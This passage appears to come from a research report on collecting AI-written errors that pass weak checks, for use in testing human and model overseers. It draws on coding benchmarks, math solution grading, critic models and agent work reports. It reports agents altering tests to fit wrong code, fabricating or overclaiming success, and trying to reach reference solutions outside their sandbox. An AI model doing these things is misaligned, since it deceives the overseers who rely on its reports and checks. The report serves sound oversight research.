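A weaker generator would supply more errors, but the mix would be different. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models more often built features that could not work together. Larger tasks are a better source of errors, but they are expensive. The *SpecBench* runs cost $38,904, or about $19 each, and some of the resulting programs are far too long for a person to review in an afternoon.

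### Patches to existing projects

Much professional programming consists of changing existing code. SWE-bench tests this with 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and writes a patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 reports that OpenAI selected after 93 developers looked for faulty tasks.

For each report, SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem themselves. Wang, Pradel and Liu took patches that three agents had written and that passed these tests, then ran the rest of each project's tests on them. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. A project's own test suite can therefore serve as a stronger check with almost no extra effort. The yield is modest, at roughly 70 such patches from three agents and 500 reports, based on the paper's percentages.

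To find more errors, the researchers built PatchDiff, a tool that gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. But two patches can behave differently without either being wrong, especially when the report is vague. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

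PatchDiff's tests are therefore useful for finding suspicious patches but cannot show whether they are wrong. If an experimenter marked every differing patch as wrong, most of the labels would lack firm support, and an overseer who correctly accepted a harmless difference would appear to have missed an error. A person has to make the final decision about each patch, which removes much of the convenience of using code.

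*UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were inadequate. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed on these tasks, the new tests showed that 92 (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, another subset, 170 of 599 passing patches on 23 such tasks (28.4%) were wrong. These rates cover only tasks with weak tests, so the rate across the whole benchmark would be much lower.

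*SWE-ABS* (2026) found far more room for improvement and strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. The agent that had ranked first, with 78.8%, fell to fifth place. Stricter tests can also reject correct code, and the new tests for 53 tasks had to be corrected because they were overfitted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from the original projects can also reject valid solutions, because developers write them to check one particular change.

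A patch can also behave correctly and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

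The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, who normally revise their work after feedback, had no chance to do so. A greater difficulty for harvesting is that maintainers can refuse a patch for many reasons, including style. A refused patch counts as a harvested error only if the reviewer found that it behaves wrongly. An experimenter who uses maintainers as the stronger check should therefore ask for the reason as well as the decision.

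### Errors from the newest agents

The most recent agents still produce errors of this kind. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 series of 20 programming requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request came in a fresh conversation, but the agent worked on the code from its earlier attempts. It could write and run its own tests, and it submitted its work when it believed it had finished. A request counted as successful if the work then passed hidden tests from the project's developers.

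Opus 5.5 completed 84% of its requests and Opus 4.8, the weakest of the ten, completed 66%. Many failures occurred because an earlier mistake was still in the code. When the agents started from the developers' correct code, they completed between 93% and 97%. This second setup is better for an experimenter who wants independent errors, though it yields fewer of them. Opus 5.5 failed 3.5% of requests in this setup, and at that rate one attempt at each of the 5,600 requests would produce about 200 errors.

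The weak check here is the agent's own testing. Cuadron and Gupta found that passing these tests barely lowered the chance that a submission was wrong. An agent that has misunderstood a request may well write tests based on the same misunderstanding. Wrong submissions that pass the agent's own tests would therefore resemble its unfiltered mistakes more closely than those that pass tests written by someone else.

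Their analysis of the failures, which models rather than people labeled, also shows what such a set would contain. For nine of the ten models, the most common failure was breaking something the request had not mentioned. Agents also left parts of the specification undone, implemented the wrong logic, or wrote new code that the program never reached. To catch these breakages, an overseer has to know how the rest of the project depends on the changed code, which the patch alone may not show.

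Harvesting at this scale can also supply well-matched correct outputs. For a separate review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt, which gave them 2,180 items. Some labels may be unfair to the agents, because a language model wrote the specifications from the hidden tests. In a trial, two models working from the developers' code solved 78% of the requests between them, and the researchers rewrote the others or kept them as hard but fair.

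## Mathematical solutions that read well and end in a wrong answer

Many mathematics problems have a single known answer, which makes solutions easy to label. For the stronger check, a program compares the last line of a solution with the reference answer, and if the two differ, the solution is wrong. Written reasoning can't be run on visible tests as code can, so the weak check is a judgement of whether the steps look sound. Readers usually accept a solution on this basis, and a scoring model can make the same kind of judgement automatically.

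Plausibility comes in degrees, unlike a pass-or-fail test result, so the experimenter has to either set a cut-off or rank the wrong solutions and keep the most plausible ones.

### Convincing wrong answers

The practice goes back to Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI. They were training a *process reward model*, which reads a solution and estimates, for each step, the probability that it is correct. Such a model learns from steps that people have labelled, and labelling is expensive. Labels on a solution with an obvious mistake are worth less, so the team looked for solutions that were likely to fool the model:

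1. A generator based on GPT-4 wrote N solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems.
2. A program compared the final answers with the reference answers to find the wrong solutions.
3. The current process reward model scored these wrong solutions.
4. Human labellers received the K highest-scoring ones and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step.
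5. The team retrained the reward model on the new labels and began again, for ten rounds in all.

Lightman and colleagues called the selected solutions "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The reward model rated each one highly even though at least one step was wrong, so each contained an error the model had not yet learned to detect.

The score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Five steps at 0.98 give 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the product falls to 0.28, so a single doubtful step is enough to push a solution down the ranking. Longer solutions also score lower, with twenty steps at 0.98 giving only 0.67. A ranking across all problems will therefore tend to favour short solutions. Ranking the solutions to each problem separately reduces this effect. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods but lacked the resources to compare them at full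 scale.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In a short first phase, before the team selected for wrong answers, 85.1% of the solutions ended in the right answer, compared with 13.2% in the main phase. Even so, 74.1% of the steps labelled in the main phase were correct, partly because labellers stopped at the first wrong one.

The team measured the benefit of the selection in a smaller simulation, using their large reward model in place of the human labellers. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Training on these was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on a random choice. The advantage seemed to shrink when the team chose 200 of the 1,000 solutions, perhaps because taking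 such a large share of the pool made the selection less selective. Retraining the small model between rounds, as the team had done in the real data collection, brought no further gain in the simulation.

The figure of 2.6 measures how efficiently a reward model learns. It doesn't measure how much harder these solutions are for a reader, which the designer of an oversight experiment would need to know. Lightman and colleagues were collecting training data, not testing their labellers, who could see the correct final answer, so they knew from the start which solutions were wrong. To turn the method into a test of overseers, an experimenter would have to hide the reference answers and add correct solutions that scored equally well.

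### A solution with one slip

A real example comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of model-written solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the following solution, shortened here.

| Step | What the solution claims | How it looks to a quick reader | Is it true? |
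|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cosine repeats every 360° | A standard fact | Yes |
| 2 | 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Simple arithmetic | Yes |
| 3 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°) | A familiar kind of identity | **No: cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ** |
| 4 | Cosine is unchanged by a minus sign, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | A standard fact | Yes |
| Answer | n = 28 | A whole number in the right range | No: n = 152 |

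The error is easy to miss because the words in step 3 are true. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given 152. The weak check is to judge the third column, where nothing looks wrong. The stronger check only compares the model's answer, 28, with the reference answer, 152. An overseer has to find the error without the reference answer, for instance by substituting a value for θ. With θ = 30°, the formula in step 3 equates 0.87 with −0.87. QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, found the error this way.

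If the reference answer is right, a wrong answer shows that a complete solution has at least one wrong step, but not which step is wrong or how many are. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, another small open model. In the 609 solutions with wrong answers, the judge rated 49.9% of the steps as correct. It found no wrong step in 18 of these solutions. Each of the 18 must have broken off too early, or had a misjudged step, a wrong reference answer or a misread final answer.

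### Locating the first wrong step

An experimenter must know where the error in a solution is to check whether an overseer rejected it for the right reason. Zheng and colleagues recorded error locations for 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. The problems range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Half of the solutions reach the right final answer.

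Experts marked only the first wrong step because whether later steps count as wrong is debatable. Step 4 above, for example, is a valid operation on a wrong value. Three experts with doctoral-level training read each solution alongside the reference solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, and they discarded about 30%. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones. The discarded solutions probably included some of the subtlest errors, which would be the most useful for testing overseers.

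Like *JudgeBench*, *ProcessBench* has no weak check. An experimenter could add one by scoring the solutions with a process reward model and keeping the wrong ones that score well. Experts have already marked where the errors are in these solutions.

The final-answer check can also locate errors without experts, though not reliably. The usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model continue a solution from each step, often eight times, and labels the step wrong if no continuation reaches the right answer. But a model continuing from step 3 above might notice that cos 208° is negative, fix the sign and reach 152. The method would then label step 3 correct. A model can also fail in every continuation from a correct step, and the method would then label that step wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels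 matched human labels from PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Ignoring continuations that had repaired an earlier mistake raised the best figure to 71%.

Labels this inaccurate cannot show an experimenter whether an overseer named the right step, and they also make poor training data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that a reward model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples located errors better than one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by Monte Carlo estimation. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low score on *ProcessBench* for a reward model trained on automatic labels.

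### How well models find it

The standard score on *ProcessBench* combines two shares. One, a, is the share of faulty solutions for which the overseer names exactly the first wrong step. The other, b, is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

**F1 = 2ab / (a + b)**

The false alarm rate is 1 − b, but the miss rate can be lower than 1 − a, because a excludes cases where the overseer rejects a faulty solution but misidentifies which step is wrong. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

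Scores fell sharply when the problems were harder and the generators stronger. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake.

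| Overseer | F1 on *ProcessBench* | F1 on *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 69.7 |

The weaker overseers accepted almost every solution. Llama accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones, as implied by its F1 of 2.5 and the average of those two shares (49.4).

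GPT-5 often rejected a faulty solution but misplaced its first error. When Pandit and colleagues asked it to judge every step, the average of its accuracies on faulty and correct solutions was 89.7% for the verdict alone and 76.7% when it also had to locate the first error. Correct solutions are scored the same way in both figures, so the 13-point gap comes entirely from the faulty ones. Because faulty solutions make up half of the average, GPT-5 must have rejected about 26% of them while marking the wrong step as the first error, and an experiment that scored only verdicts would count all of these as successes.

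The generator also affected how easily overseers caught errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught Claude Sonnet 4's wrong steps most easily and Gemini's least easily, so Gemini did worst on its own errors. This fits the earlier finding in *Variation in Verification* that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. The overseer's reasoning effort also changes the result. When judging every step, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at low reasoning effort and 74.6 at high. A majority vote over up to sixteen quick judgements by a smaller model in the same family brought no meaningful gain. Results for a model overseer are hard to compare unless the experimenter reports its reasoning effort.

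Errors can be hard to locate even in school arithmetic, because a mistake may become visible only some steps after it was made. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) presents a checking method that tries to distinguish the original mistake from the visible one. On the GSM8K part of *ProcessBench*, it found the first wrong step in 68% to 81% of faulty solutions, depending on the underlying model, and accepted 91% to 95% of correct ones. But o1-mini had located 88.9% of the same errors in 2024, so the choice of model may matter more than the method.

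### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose the cosine solution above had applied its false formula again, turning cos 28° into cos 152°. The two sign errors would cancel, and the solution would end with n = 152. The final-answer check would label it correct even though it relies on a false formula. Harvesting errors by final answer always misses such solutions, however many samples the experimenter draws.

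Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues found that the rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote the solutions. Xie, Zhao and colleagues examined 388 right-answer solutions, of which 194 had at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all the steps were wrong. These last two figures are less certain because a language model judged the steps.

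Some wrong steps do no harm because the model later corrects them. This matters most for models that reason at length before answering. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 reasoning texts (562 of them on mathematics) that average 4,418 tokens and have error labels for each section. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that these labels can omit errors the model later corrected, so its own annotators marked those errors too. For most oversight experiments, a corrected error should not make a solution count as wrong. The experimenter has to decide how to treat corrected errors before counting, since the decision affects the measured rate of wrong reasoning.

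Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning also inflate the false alarm rate. An overseer who read every Omni-MATH solution perfectly and rejected each one with a wrong step would appear, when scored against the final answers, to raise false alarms on 51.8% of the solutions with right answers. The simplest remedy is to ask the overseer only whether the final answer is right, so that the question matches the label. If the experiment is about reasoning, someone has to read the right-answer solutions and remove the faulty ones. The wrong-answer solutions don't need to be read, because their final answers already show that they contain an error.

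Most process reward models are poor at catching such cases, although they are meant to do so. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the 521 solutions in *ProcessBench* that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd, a widely used model trained on Monte Carlo labels, located the error in 13.9% of cases, averaged over the four problem sources. Their own model did best, at 58.1%, and every model by other teams scored below 50%.

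Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of these models have shifted towards judging the final answer. Four of them gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Such a model is a questionable weak check for harvesting, because the experimenter wants wrong solutions whose reasoning looks right, and the model would tend to select ones whose answers look right.

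### Grading the whole proof

A proof problem has no short answer that faulty reasoning could reach by luck, so the stronger check is a grader who reads the whole argument. The weak check is still how plausible the argument looks. Under the strict grading standard in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a proof passes only if every step is correct and justified, no case is missing, and the solution proves what the problem asked. It must also check that the conditions of any theorem it uses hold.

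Grading proofs finds errors that comparing answers would miss. In one solution in *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general after showing it for only one value. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. Human graders caught both errors, but an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted both steps. Neither step contains a miscalculation, so a reader has to look for what is missing and can't rely on redoing the arithmetic.

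This kind of grading is slow. Pandit and colleagues report spending more than 500 hours on 200 solutions, an average of more than two and a half hours each, even though the graders had official solutions to consult. Using models as graders would be cheaper, but they can be too generous. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), people and models graded AI-written proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 made some significant errors and gave some of the competing models higher scores than the human graders did. If such a grader labeled the set, flawed proofs would be marked correct whenever it missed their errors.

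For research-level proofs, referee reports can serve as the stronger check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contributed problems from their own research and referees examined AI-written solutions. The referees explained what each error they recorded was as well as where it occurred, so an overseer scores only if it gives the right reason. The test has only 16 proofs, with 24 recorded errors in 13 of them, and the three correct proofs are too few to measure false alarms. The referees also did not record every error, so an overseer may raise a valid objection that is missing from the reports.

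*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models often "prove" false statements. Any such proof must contain an error, so an experimenter who knows the statement is false can label the proof wrong without reading it. Like a wrong final answer, this label doesn't show where the error is. False statements also introduce a new weakness, because an overseer may reject the proof after finding a counterexample to the statement, without examining the argument. Correct outputs have to come from other problems, since a false statement has no correct proof.

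The strictest grader is a program that checks every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Models have to write their proofs in Lean first, which they often fail to do. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced a verified proof for only 33.5% of graduate-level problems, though newer models probably do better. A failed attempt in Lean also doesn't show that the same model's natural-language proof was wrong, and a successful one may take a different route from that proof.

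*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check written proofs piece by piece, because checking only the overall claim can miss a false step. If a proof argues from A to B and then from B to C, Lean may confirm that C follows from A even though the step to B is false. The system splits the proof into small claims and translates the suspicious ones into Lean. It also scores how well each translation preserves the original meaning, since Lean can verify a translated claim that differs from the one in the proof.

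On 350 olympiad-style problems, GPT-5.4 gave the exact right verdict for 72.3% of proofs without the Lean evidence and 81.4% with it. For a faulty proof, an exact verdict means naming the first wrong step. On 200 university-level problems, the Lean evidence raised the figure from 75.0% to 84.5%. The system still misses the exact verdict for nearly one olympiad proof in five, so it is better suited to showing a human grader where to look first than to labelling a harvested set on its own.

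## Long answers and agent work checked by people or by later results

Much of the work that models do, such as a data analysis or a long set of changes to a company's software, has neither hidden tests nor a reference answer, but someone with enough time could still find errors in it. To harvest these errors, the experimenter replaces the two tests with a quick judgement and a slow one. The weak check is the approval the work gets in ordinary use, such as a high score from a rater or the agent's own statement that it has finished. For the stronger check, an expert reads the output closely, someone runs the work again, or the experimenter waits to see whether it fails in use.

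The outputs have to come from work that passed the quick judgement. Collecting errors that people have already reported produces a very different set, although those errors have the advantage of coming with a description.

### Bugs that a rater had already noticed

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to test whether a model could help people review code. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer and writes a critique, a list of comments attached to quoted lines. Contractors ranked critiques, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly. Contractors had inserted bugs into most of the training answers.

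The team tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that raters had found in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote critiques. They could run the code and typically spent about fifty minutes on each answer. Other contractors, who were given a description of the known bug, then compared four critiques of the same answer without knowing who or what had written them.

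On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Critiques by contractors who edited a CriticGPT critique were preferred to those by unaided contractors in 60% of comparisons. These percentages measure raters' preferences, not how often a critique found the bug. The models also invented more problems and raised more trivial ones than people did, while the edited critiques fell in between.

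CriticGPT's smaller lead on detected bugs has at least two possible causes. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The contractors' critiques of detected bugs also more often covered every severe problem.

The contractors did better on this set because a rater had already noticed every fault in it. This filter keeps the errors that a first reader catches and discards the ones that a first reader misses, which is the opposite of what a weak check does. McAleese and colleagues also found that the detected bugs were less severe on average. The errors in the two sets therefore differ in how severe they were, how noticeable they were, and who made them.

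### Answers that a first rater called flawless

Another experiment in the same study comes much closer to harvesting. McAleese and colleagues took a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless" and had CriticGPT write one critique of each answer. When the critique raised a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. The search found hundreds of errors, even though CriticGPT had trained on code and most of the tasks did not involve code.

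These errors had passed the weak check, because a person had read the answers and approved them. When the team had other contractors re-rate "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that critiques quadruple the number of errors found. If CriticGPT had flagged one answer in four, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same rate as without critiques.

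A set built this way contains only errors that the critic can raise, and another model of the same family may find those unusually easy to spot. Reviewers may also accept a fault that isn't there, since they read an argument for it before deciding. CriticGPT's published sample critiques include at least one invented bug and several overstated ones. To limit both problems, the experimenter can send reviewers a random sample of the answers the critic did not flag, and have a second reviewer examine every alleged error without seeing the critique.

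The side experiment on competition programming shows how much the source of the errors can matter. Contractors saw one passing and one failing program for the same problem and had twenty minutes to pick the right one without running either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect they used far more computation to find passing programs for such hard problems than to write the critiques. They used an early critic and only one critique per program, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger critic could do.

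### When an agent tests its own work

An agent's own tests can serve as the weak check, as they did in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied this in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, using 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method that predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into a mesh of small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent programs, both of which let the model run code and revise it. One program, SimpleAgent, told the model to write and run tests, and accepted a submission only if the last thing the model ran had finished without an error.

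Of 1,020 attempts, 94 ended without a submission that could be evaluated, usually because the agent had run out of budget. The researchers ran the programs from the other 926 on fixed inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program; 249 (27%) were wrong. Three models then read the record of each failed attempt to identify what was wrong with the agent's own checks, and a fourth settled disagreements. An attempt could have several weaknesses.

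| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested too few conditions | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a regular cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that its method was right |
| Made the same mistake in code and tests | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used that reading in both |
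| Changed the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted a late revision that it had never run |
| Accepted almost any result | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the quantity it was measuring |

The three models gave different sets of labels for 145 of the 249 attempts, so the shares are approximate. In more than a quarter of the failures, the agent's tests contained the same mistake as the program, so an overseer who reads the tests and sees them pass could mistake this for independent evidence that the program is correct.

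Not all of the 249 are harvested errors in the strict sense, because a program that the agent changed after its last test never passed that test in its submitted form. The experimenter should save the agent's tests, rerun them on the submitted version, and keep only the programs that pass. Whether to keep programs whose tests the agent had altered depends on whether the overseer will see those tests.

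Hamdi and colleagues also tried a much stricter weak check. A second agent, the tester, wrote its own tests from the task description and ran them on a compiled version of the program, without seeing the source code. Only the tester could approve the submission. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong, compared with 10 when the roles were reversed. The 85 attempts with Astra as coder cost $65.72, or about $11 per error, so collecting a hundred errors would cost roughly $1,100 if the rate held. Those errors would probably be more useful than a larger number from a single agent, because each would have passed tests written by a different model.

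Researchers also have to hide the stronger check from the generator. In preliminary runs, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, and the researchers had to isolate the agents. In the final runs, agents with internet access downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. That repository contained the earlier tasks, but an agent that found the reference solutions to the current tasks could pass without solving them.

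### When an agent says that it has finished

Some agents do no testing that anyone can inspect, so the user has only their claim that the job is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such claims with what actually happened. The main source was 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. A program checks whether the task succeeded by comparing the company's final records with the correct ones.

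The agents failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to", and checked 200 of the classifications by hand. In 616 failures (36%), the agent claimed success. In 753, it either admitted that it could not finish or passed the customer on to someone else, and the other 361 were unclear. Only the 616 would enter a harvested set, because an agent that admits failure leaves an overseer nothing to detect.

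False claims made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer can look at the device and see whether the problem is gone. Advani suspects that this explains the difference, though one setting of this kind can't establish that. If Advani is right, experimenters would collect few such errors wherever the user can easily check the result.

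Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to tell the false claims from true successes. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to accept claims from agents that closed with confident language. Newer models may do better. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

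The classifier's success may partly reflect how the set was built. Advani chose the false claims by their wording but did not apply the same filter to the successful runs, so the two groups may differ in style for reasons unrelated to whether the work was done. Hiding the thirty most telling words from the classifier made almost no difference, so those words alone don't explain the result. Still, in a set meant for testing overseers, the successful runs should be limited to those in which the agent also claims success.

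Submission alone is an even weaker check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study by Mehta of 1,750 coding runs, in which one model always submitted something but had solved the task only 44% of the time. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents fabricated success, with false evidence, in 26% of failed runs, and began doing so when they could no longer recover from an earlier mistake. The miss rate for these fabrications should be measured separately from the rate for honest errors, as it should for the compiler that looked up stored answers.

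### Checking a report against what the agent did

Developers who hand a long job to an agent often read only its report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one conversation, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said they would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every database command because each piece of text it processed began with a comment.

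Here the user's re-run was the stronger check. Yang and colleagues first collected 395 similar claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. But an agent's admission is not enough to label a claim. The researchers left 56 of the claims unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. Of the other 339, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests.

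This collection has the same bias as OpenAI's detected bugs, since it includes an error only if a user noticed something wrong. To measure how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the record of the agent's work, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). This sample includes claims that no user had challenged, so it is a much better source for testing overseers.

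The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it, but an unsupported claim may still be true. The work can also be sound when the report is wrong. One agent correctly created four files, adding four pending tasks, but reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14. An experimenter therefore has to label items according to whether the overseer is judging the report or the work. An agent may also repeat false claims that originated elsewhere. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents without verifying them.

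Errors that people have caught can help an overseer learn what to look for, even though they would make a misleading test. Yang and colleagues used patterns in the noticed errors to design a checking procedure for GPT-6 Astra and tried it on the random sample. When asked simply to look for unfaithful claims, Astra missed 40% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the faithful ones. With the procedure, it missed 13% and wrongly flagged 2%.

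For these comparisons, Astra could read the whole record of the agent's work, which a busy developer might not do. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) tests whether such records help a reviewing agent find defects in the resulting code. It also cites an analysis by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of successful runs involved poor practice, such as blind retries or missing verification. If the overseer sees the record, the instructions should specify whether to reject a correct result because of poor practice.

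### Errors that experts labelled one by one

When no earlier approval exists, the experimenter can have experts read everything. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built a dataset called ReaLMistake in this way. It contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 to three kinds of task:

- writing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements
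- deciding whether each part of a claim has support in a given text
- answering a factual question, or recognising that the question itself contains a mistake

Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled the responses as containing an error or not, and explained the errors. One person annotated each response and another verified it, which took about 90 hours, or six minutes per response. The published error rates imply about 650 faulty responses.

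Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks on which models often failed but people could agree about the answer. They avoided specialist subjects and very long texts, which would have been too hard to label, and summarisation, because people disagree about which points a summary should include. ReaLMistake therefore covers errors that a careful reader can confirm within minutes. The models of the time still did badly. A 2024 version of GPT-4 caught only about 12% of the errors in GPT-4's answers to the second and third kinds of task. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment also found that models caught more errors on average when the prompt listed "error" before "no error" among the possible verdicts.

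ReaLMistake has no weak check, so some of its errors may be obvious. An experimenter could add a weak check by giving other readers a minute with each response and keeping only the wrong responses they accept. The same step would work for the reports that Yang and colleagues labelled, which are newer and come from real work.

### Cost, disagreement and errors that nobody finds

Finding errors through expert review takes a long time mainly because most approved work is sound. Suppose that reviewers find a serious error in 6% of approved answers and spend fifty minutes on each answer, the median time that OpenAI's contractors took to write a critique. They would need nearly 1,400 hours to read about 1,670 answers and collect 100 errors. If a critic first selected a set of answers in which 24% had serious errors, reviewers would need to read only about 420, which would take about 350 hours.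 However, the errors collected would be biased towards those the critic can flag.

Experts also disagree with one another. The patches that METR's maintainers reviewed included 47 that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which patches were human-written, and they would have accepted only 68% of those 47. Most disagreements seem to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance. They also worked on old problems and without the projects' usual automated checks.

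METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The correction is reasonable for an average, but it doesn't show which contributions the maintainers wrongly refused, and a harvested set needs a label for each item. It is safer to count a contribution as wrong only if two maintainers independently find that it behaves wrongly. The experimenter can put items on which the maintainers disagree into a separate group and report the overseer's results with and without them.

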